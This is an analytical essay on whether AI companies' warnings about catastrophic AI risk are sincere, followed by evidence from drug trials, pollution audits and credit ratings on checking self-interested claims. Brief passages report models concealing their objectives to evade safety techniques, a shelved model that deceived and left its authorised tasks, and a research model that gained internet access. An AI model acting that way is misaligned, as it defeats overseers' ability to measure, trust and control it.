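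Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October, is a good place to look for advertising because its purpose was to sell shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It also disclosed that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

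The disclosure about measurement is hard to explain as advertising. A threat to civilisation may make a product sound powerful, but a warning that the company might lose track of whether its product can be trusted gives investors no reason to buy shares. Disclosing the risk also protected the company, though, because shareholders sue over risks a company leaves out. In the same document, the founders presented Anthropic as a company that exists largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay thinks AI's enormous risk, together with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point.

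Investors paid $83 a share despite the warning, and the price closed at $97 on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Whether the warning helped is unclear, because Anthropic was growing fast and had just become profitable, which would have attracted buyers anyway.

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders were worried before they had anything to advertise. In October 2013, before OpenAI existed and when Amodei did not work in technology, he discussed the danger of superintelligent AI with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The written record is 62 pages long. In 2017, Amodei, by then an ordinary employee of OpenAI, hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to the company's executives.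 Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company would raise money and win. The same year, Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to get them to cooperate, which is also the main idea of his September 2026 essay.

Altman's warnings have been less consistent than Amodei's, so they are weaker evidence of a settled belief. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023, after ChatGPT had made the company famous, he said he didn't think people would go extinct. But a company that used fear to sell its products would presumably have warned more as it grew, and Altman's warnings faded. The critics have a better case about 2026, when OpenAI sharpened its warnings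 in the same month that it filed draft papers for a share sale.

The leaders of the largest technology companies have mostly played down the danger of AI, which is some evidence against the idea that frightening people helps sell it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, said that he had never worried about the technology. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an established company may gain less from dramatic warnings than a young one that has to raise billions. Oil companies that privately knew about global warming also spent years casting doubt on it, and most people expect a company with a dangerous product to play down the danger.

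Alexander also argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

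The first of these results depends on the question's wording. In the previous round, in 2023, Grace's team asked 2,778 researchers about extinction in several ways, and between 38 and 51 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of those contacted responded, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. It is safer to say that a large minority of AI researchers, perhaps half, put the chance that high. Their estimates are still close to Amodei's, which Nolan gives as between 10 and 25 per cent, so academics do not consider the danger he warns of absurd.

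Alexander is less careful about individuals. He offers Geoffrey Hinton as a pioneer with no ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for a decade before leaving in 2023 to speak about the dangers. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI may destroy humanity.

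Together, these points make it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. But he could have sincerely believed in it for years and still be wrong about it, or still profit from the warnings.

### Distraction from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues in The Star's report that the real danger is in the present, from job losses, wider surveillance and the concentration of power. If journalists and legislators have limited time, any time they spend on extinction is time they don't spend on surveillance, so her argument doesn't depend on anyone having planned the distraction.

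The companies' own statements are hard to reconcile with a plan to distract. Amodei has warned repeatedly that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs. Anthropic discussed in its prospectus cyberattacks criminals had already carried out with AI, governments that might use it to watch their citizens, public anger over data centres, and the danger that AI would concentrate wealth and power. Gilardi and Hoes's experiment also suggests that such a plan would not work.

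Whittaker's complaint about power is harder to answer, because a company can discuss the concentration of power openly while becoming an example of it. Anthropic described that danger to investors in a document meant to raise more than $80 billion. Whittaker and Amodei could agree on the list of harms and still disagree about whether his company should contribute to them, so her objection has little to do with distraction.

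### Regulatory capture

David Sacks makes this accusation more forcefully than anyone else. After Amodei's September essay, he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He told them to go ahead and stop asking for anything in return, and said that product liability, not a system of government approvals, should discipline the industry (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He reasons that a company that wants to go slower can do so tomorrow, and that if it makes its restraint depend on new rules for everybody, it may really be after the rules.

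Antitrust law is part of the answer to Sacks's question. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break it, and Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. But the question still applies to everything one company can do alone.

*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". The timing invites suspicion because Amodei's essay followed within days, but the content of the resignation does not support it. Anthropic would have had to arrange for one of its own researchers to accuse it of gambling with people's lives a few weeks before it asked the public to buy its shares.

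Companies' positions on bills are better evidence of their motives than their essays are. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The bill did not cover small developers, so large companies could not have used it to drive them out of business, and it would have done little to protect anyone from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, some of which limited the state's power to act before harm occurred, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

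OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony a year earlier, when he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. It looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation than regulatory capture, because a company trying to hold back its rivals through regulation would want some rules. The lobbying record therefore supports the charge of hypocrisy against OpenAI, which had praised regulation in general, but weakens the charge of capture.

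Anthropic's record is different because it has supported more rules. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 leave out some of the benefits companies usually seek from regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as opposing any broad ban on state AI laws and wanting federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also says that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Sacks wants liability without regulation and Amodei wants both, so they are closer on liability than their quarrel suggests. These are only proposals, and Anthropic has yet to show which of them it would give up in negotiating a real bill.

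Capture could also protect the leading company from its closest rivals, because if all the leading companies have to slow down together, whichever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei recommended coordinated pacing in September partly because developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Coordinated pacing is not sinister in itself, since the companies would not support a plan that ruined them. But the leader gives up little by backing it, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence about its motives.

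### Sincere and still the wrong person

Karpf thinks nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally. People who regard Amodei as the good AI executive will see responsible leadership in it, and those who regard him as a huckster will see more salesmanship. Karpf takes neither view, because he trusts Amodei's sincerity, though not Altman's or Elon Musk's, but thinks good intentions get distorted in predictable ways. His example is effective altruism, a movement that set out to find the most effective ways to do good and ended up buying a castle. He would prefer tougher enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to a system that the industry designs for itself.

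The 2013 discussion shows that Amodei's fear predates his company, but Karpf worries about how running a company worth more than a trillion dollars affects the judgment of someone with that fear.

Amodei's other 2026 essays also divided readers, though along different lines. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that the remedies were too weak, since Amodei reaffirmed that Anthropic would keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the November essay, in which Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Sacks told CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*,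 2026).

Sacks thinks that Amodei exaggerates the danger, while Mowshowitz thinks that he understates it. A self-interested executive might exaggerate it to win favourable rules, or understate it to reassure staff and customers that the work is worth doing. Critics who assume that self-interest could only lead him to exaggerate overlook how much reassurance his essays also contain.

### Pledges that changed

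Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic said it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, and many people took this as a promise to pause.

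On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that language. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of Anthropic's former commitments are now in the second category, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

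In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund found a footnote with an escape clause to the old promise. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it, letting Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding and had not corrected it. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid noticing danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

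Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to leaving in place a promise that the company would not honour. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, although it still largely assesses its own work. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

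By dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic also gave up one of the clearest ways it had to prove that it meant its warnings, a loss both sides tend to overlook. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, as Williams and Freund note, and might have pushed governments to act. The 2023 policy at least named abilities that outsiders could ask about, while Amodei's November promise to stop depends on a change in the company's own beliefs, which it has strong commercial reasons to avoid.

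OpenAI has loosened pledges too. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a team studying how to control superintelligent AI. The team broke up less than a year later, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, and reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. By November 2026 OpenAI was saying that its requirements were stricter than before and were slowing its releases.

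These revisions are evidence of commercial pressure but poor evidence of hype or regulatory capture. A company that wanted to look dangerous, or to impose costly rules on its rivals, would have done better to keep its own strict rules and advertise them.

### Acts that cost money

Two days after Anthropic loosened its policy, it refused the US Department of War's demand that contractors accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic would keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and label it a "supply chain risk", a label Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company.

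The contract at stake was worth $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*. That was a small sum for a company that raised $30 billion the same month. The government's retaliation was more serious. A senior official had promised to make Anthropic "pay a price", Scientific American reported. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department imposed the label. In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to hear the case. Anthropic has warned investors that customers may delay or abandon purchases because of the dispute, Nolan reports.

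Anthropic knew about the threats when it refused, so the refusal is one of the few acts in the record that an insincere company would probably have avoided. It shows that Anthropic will lose money to keep certain limits on how customers use Claude, but it is not direct evidence that the company believes AI could cause human extinction. Amodei also did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. The refusal also won Anthropic admirers, as Slingshot's respondents showed, though the company could not have counted on that.

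In the same statement, Amodei said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A cynic can explain this sacrifice more easily, because any American AI company with Chinese competitors would want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, as Amodei does.

OpenAI has also accepted delays. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

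These acts count for less than they seem to, because caution also made business sense. After the Hugging Face break-in that summer, another failure could have brought lawsuits and strict new laws, and few customers want an assistant that deceives them. A company that cared only about money might well have shelved the model too. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Still, the delay is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the companies release whatever they have as soon as they can.

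Anthropic has taken two of the steps it recommends to others. Amodei reported in November that outside evaluators had begun work inside the company. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic also limits how fast it lets AI build the next generation of AI, with a wait of 14 days. That is less than a quarter of the wait that Amodei's proposed law would impose on everyone, which is perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's argument about rivals would lead one to expect this gap, and Sacks would expect it too.

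### People who left

Employees who resign give up something, unlike executives who write essays. Coxon probably lost millions of dollars in shares by leaving Anthropic, according to Alexander. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares after journalists reported it. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a non-profit that studies alignment. He later put the chance of disaster soon after human-level AI arrives at about half.

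People who leave in this way have no shares to promote and no company to protect from competition, yet they give much the same warning as their former employers. This is strong evidence that belief in the danger is common inside the laboratories and was not invented for marketing. But these people are not a random sample of the staff, because those who think the danger is small have no reason to resign over it.

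The resignations weaken the charge of hype but strengthen the charge of hypocrisy, because Coxon and Kokotajlo share their former employers' fears and concluded that the employers were not acting on them. OpenAI's exit agreement adds to the suspicion, since it made it expensive for the people who knew most to warn the public about the company while the company was openly warning the public about AI.

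Some of the frankest statements come from people who still work at the companies. Replying to Coxon, Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI, a small news site. He said this a few weeks before a share sale, when it would have been poor advertising. His statement also makes it more pressing to ask why Anthropic keeps building AI.

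### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The companies reply that if they stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. In its revised policy, Anthropic argued that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Amodei adds that a careful company at the front improves the others, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

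There is some evidence for this effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since done so. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these policies. Anthropic could hardly have had this influence if it had been a research institute with no models to sell.

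Newport's comparison with Ford leaves out the danger from other companies, on which this defence rests. Ford can protect its customers by no longer selling trucks that catch fire, whatever other carmakers do. But Anthropic's customers would be in as much danger as everyone else if another company's system escaped human control, even if Anthropic had stopped building AI. Newport is right to demand that a sincere company stop only if stopping would reduce the danger, which is the point in dispute. He also believes that companies can build useful AI without moving towards such a catastrophe. If he is right, the defence is unconvincing and companies don't need it.

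Mowshowitz has a more damaging objection, because he accepts that the danger is real. He argues that Anthropic's progress spurs its rivals to build faster as well as more carefully, and that even the standards it pulls them towards are far too low. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field, and he concedes in a footnote that a company can also improve the others from behind, though less powerfully. If so, the wish to improve the industry justifies joining the race but not leading it. To justify leading, Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

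Companies can also influence each other to lower their standards. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's revision in February as permission to weaken their own promises. OpenAI had already allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals' conduct, and Anthropic now does something similar with its stricter measures. Each company can therefore cite the other as a reason to do less. Every developer in the race can use this defence, including the less careful ones whose conduct is supposed to justify it.

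A joint slowdown would solve this, and both companies have proposed one. In June, Anthropic suggested a worldwide suspension of work on the most advanced AI, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star reported that observers widely considered this almost impossible to arrange soon. A promise with such a condition commits a company to very little. At the time, both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks. Williams and Freund argued in the spring that if the problem really is coordination, Anthropic should by its own logic be campaigning much harder for regulation. Amodei's essays of September and November partly met that demand, and Sacks promptly took them as proof of regulatory capture.

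The acts in the table differ in how much the companies gave up and in how easily someone who assumes the worst about them could explain the acts.

| Act | What it cost | What it suggests about motives |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei discusses the danger of AI, 2013 | Nothing | Strong evidence against invented fear; silent on his present policies |
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047, 2024 | Consistency with its earlier call for licensing | Against capture; for hypocrisy and ordinary resistance to regulation |
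| Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI, 2024; Coxon leaves Anthropic, 2026 | $2 million at risk for Kokotajlo; probably millions for Coxon | Against hype; for the charge that the companies don't act on their fears |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Trust among close observers | For commercial pressure; little bearing on hype or capture |
| Anthropic refuses the military's terms, February 2026 | A $200 million contract, federal customers and a damaging label | Against distraction and against profit as the only motive; little bearing on belief in extinction |
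| Anthropic cuts off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party | Several hundred million dollars, by its own account | Mixed, because it also suits Anthropic's interest in staying ahead of China |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra and pauses training, autumn 2026 | About a month's delay to a main product; 11 days of work on its most capable models | Against speed at any price; also fits fear of lawsuits and lost customers |
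| Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it may become less able to measure alignment, October 2026 | Little | Weakly against hype |
| Amodei opposes a broad ban on state laws and a shield from liability, November 2026 | Nothing until there is a bill to negotiate | Weakly against capture |
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators and waits 14 days under its own speed limit, autumn 2026 | Some secrecy and a little time | Against hype if it lasts; compatible with capture if Anthropic wants rivals to bear the same costs |
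| Anthropic sells shares, November 2026 | Nothing; it raised $81.3 billion | For commercial ambition; compatible with sincere fear only if the race defence holds |

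## Field evidence from other industries on making interested claims credible

Drug makers, factories and banks vouched for their own products long before AI companies did, and researchers have checked some of their claims against better evidence. The results give some idea of how much self-interest distorts such claims and which outside checks reduce the distortion.

### How much a sponsor's interest distorts research

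The best measurements come from medicine. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), which pooled papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if half of independent studies found that a type of product worked, about 64 per cent of company-sponsored ones would.

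Lundh and his colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored studies and the others in how well they randomised patients, kept track of them or reported all the outcomes they had measured. The company-sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and researchers who is getting the drug. A doctor who checked each trial for the standard faults would therefore find nothing to explain the companies' more favourable results. This gives some support to the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment, who marked down even rigorous trials if a company had paid for them.

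A company can influence a result through choices that the standard list doesn't cover. It can test its drug against a weak dose of a rival's, study only the questions whose answers it expects to like, or describe its results generously. Conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in the others. But bias may not explain the whole gap in results, because companies have good reason to run expensive trials only on drugs they expect to work, while public funders often pick questions whose answers nobody can predict. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low, so the figure of 1.27 is a fair guide to the difference in results but a poorer guide to how much of that difference is bias.

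Tobacco companies gave the public a much stronger reason for suspicion. In 1954 American cigarette makers promised in newspaper advertisements to pay for research into smoking and health. They funded a lot of research, much of it competent, but a large part concerned other causes of disease. When evidence grew that secondhand smoke also causes lung cancer, the industry set out to "deny, downplay, distort and dismiss" it, in the words of the European Environment Agency. In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. This history did much to make "industry-funded" a term of abuse. It also shows why checking studies one at a time isn't enough, since a company can fund many sound studies and still mislead people by leaving out the one that matters.

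### Auditors who worked for the plants they inspected

An obvious remedy is to have someone else check the claims, but that person must also be paid. In 1996, the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to undergo a yearly audit by a private firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution from the pipes and chimneys, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

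The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements at all.

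Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants required to have these audits in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to the plants and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000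 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges' staff to some of the plants still under it. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, but 59 per cent were over it in the repeat readings. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges' staff found only 19 per cent. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because writing down a passing figure was cheaper than measuring.

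Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, but some continued. For suspended particles, 39 per cent of audit readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the new scheme. Judging whether a particular firm was trustworthy wouldn't have helped, because the same firm's reports were fairly reliable at one factory and close to worthless at another.

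About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because they expected the regulator to act on an honest audit. The regulator used its harshest measures, a closure warning or a disconnected power supply, in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

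The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and brings a benefit of $7,300.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and her colleagues argue that they would have been weak separately. Auditors could have taken higher pay without reporting accurately if nobody checked their readings, and if checks were the only change, plants would still have hired auditors known for leniency. There is some evidence on pay for accuracy. When it began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants stayed level. But the researchers didn't randomise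 the timing, so something else that season might have caused the rise. The experiment also couldn't show whether, over ten years, the engineering colleges might start to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies face the same conflict in a richer market. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until the early 1970s investors bought the ratings, but since then the company or bank selling the bond has usually chosen and paid the agency. Mortgage-backed securities with top ratings collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

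Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help to separate the effect of payment from ordinary error. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency that both judged collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt. The team that monitored the products was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the size of the gap predicted which ratings the agency would later cut. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but in both, similar people judged similar borrowers, which makes incompetence a poor explanation.

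A few large agencies dominate the credit rating market, and each has a valuable name to lose if it misleads investors. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but think recent American history shows that this isn't enough without oversight. Reforms have left borrowers choosing and paying the agencies that rate them. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the agencies to agree to payment in advance, so that a borrower who disliked a grade could not withhold the fee, but the borrower could still take its next bond elsewhere. Later legislation restricted the other services that agencies may sell to the companies they rate. In 2013 Duflo and her colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor.

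### Deciding in advance what counts as success

An honest researcher can also mislead people by measuring many things and reporting only the best result. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing still has a one in 40 chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If a trial has ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one will look like a success is about 22 per cent. Measures such as heart attacks, blood pressure and deaths are related, so the real figure would be lower, but the researcher would face the same temptation to report only the best result.

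Registration removes the choice by having researchers enter a trial's main measure, called the primary outcome, in a public database before the trial starts. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

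Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials could have reported success, depending on whether the two successful trials were among the twelve. That would be a success rate of 48 to 56 per cent, almost the same as before 2000. Of the earlier papers, 23 per cent did not say which outcome was primary.

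Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the rise in trials that found no benefit. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60 per cent before 2000 and 64 per cent after). Journals' preference for positive results would not produce more failures, and nearly all trials of this size get published. Company influence would also favour positive results, yet companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 trials after 2000, and 21 of those found no benefit.

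Two rival explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care has improved, which leaves less for a new drug to add. The funder had become more closely involved in running its trials, and took part directly in nearly 80 per cent of those published after 2000. Because registration began for every trial at about the same time, a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call registration the cause. The results on secondary measures are the best reason to think it was a large part of the cause, because they show what researchers could have reported under the old rules.

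Registration constrains only the choice a researcher makes after seeing the results. It would not have stopped the tobacco companies, which could have registered every study and still avoided the awkward questions.

### An institute that both sides pay for

The checks described so far apply mostly to reassurances, but a dispute over air pollution in the 1990s tested a warning. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study by the American Cancer Society, covering 552,138 adults, found a corresponding gap of 17 per cent for fine particles. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on both studies in setting its first standard for fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress wanted to see the raw data, but the researchers had promised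 the participants confidentiality.

Harvard and the Cancer Society turned to the Health Effects Institute, a Boston research body that had itself grown partly out of a similar dispute. Its then president, Greenbaum (2012), told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that the institute was "born out of controversy" between the EPA and vehicle makers in the 1970s. The agency and the industry each provide about half of its core money. Both must approve its board members, none of whom may currently work for a sponsor. One committee chooses and oversees research, and another reviews it. The institute publishes all results, including findings of no effect, and takes no position on policy.

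The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute chose the people who worked on it. The institute appointed a panel of nine experts and excluded anyone who had been involved in the original studies. People with opinions on the new standard could serve, and two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about this kind of research. The panel invited applications, received 13, and weighed whether applicants had done research to support one side's position, worked closely with the original researchers or helped write the EPA's scientific case. It chose a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

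The team got the original data under a written agreement to keep participants' details confidential and to return or destroy its copies at the end. It wrote its analysis plan before starting, and the institute opened the plan to public comment in April 1998. The original researchers answered questions and could publish a reply, but did not take part in the analysis.

Krewski's team checked a sample of the records, found a few errors, and recalculated the main results. The increase in deaths came out at 28 per cent instead of 26 for the Six Cities study, and 18 per cent instead of 17 for the Cancer Society study. The team then tried to overturn the results by adding variables that the first researchers had left out and by using different statistical models. The link between particles and deaths survived, but it was weaker in some tests, such as when the team allowed for similarities between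 neighbouring cities or added sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal and oil. The team concluded that more than one pollutant in city air might be responsible. Readers therefore got a better warning than the original, because it listed the points that were less certain.

### Which features did the work

| | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who sees the data | Is the test fixed beforehand? | How errors come to light |
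|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits, old rules | The plant | The plant | Auditor and plant | Yes, but the plant knows the date | Rarely |
| Gujarat audits, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central fund, at a set rate | Auditor, plus a second team for a fifth of readings | Yes, and the second visit is a surprise | Repeat readings, which affect pay |
| Credit ratings | The borrower | The borrower | Agency and borrower | Yes, but borrowers can design a bond to fit | Often only when borrowers default |
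| Registered heart trials | Nobody; the researchers test their own trial | The government, usually with company help | The researchers; the plan is public | Yes | Readers compare the paper with the plan |
| Air pollution reanalysis | An expert panel, by competition | Regulator and industry together | An outside team, under a secrecy agreement | Largely, after public comment | An audit of records, then a separate review |

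The strongest evidence concerns who picks and pays the checker, because the Gujarat experiment changed both and had a randomised comparison group. Picking may matter more than paying. Vehicle makers supplied about half of the core funds of the institute that upheld a finding against their interests, and drug companies contributed to nearly all of the heart trials that found no benefit. In neither case could the company replace the people doing the work if it disliked the result, and a sponsor that can't do that has little way to reward leniency. But no experiment has separated the effects of picking and paying, and a sponsor that can stop funding the work next year still has some influence.

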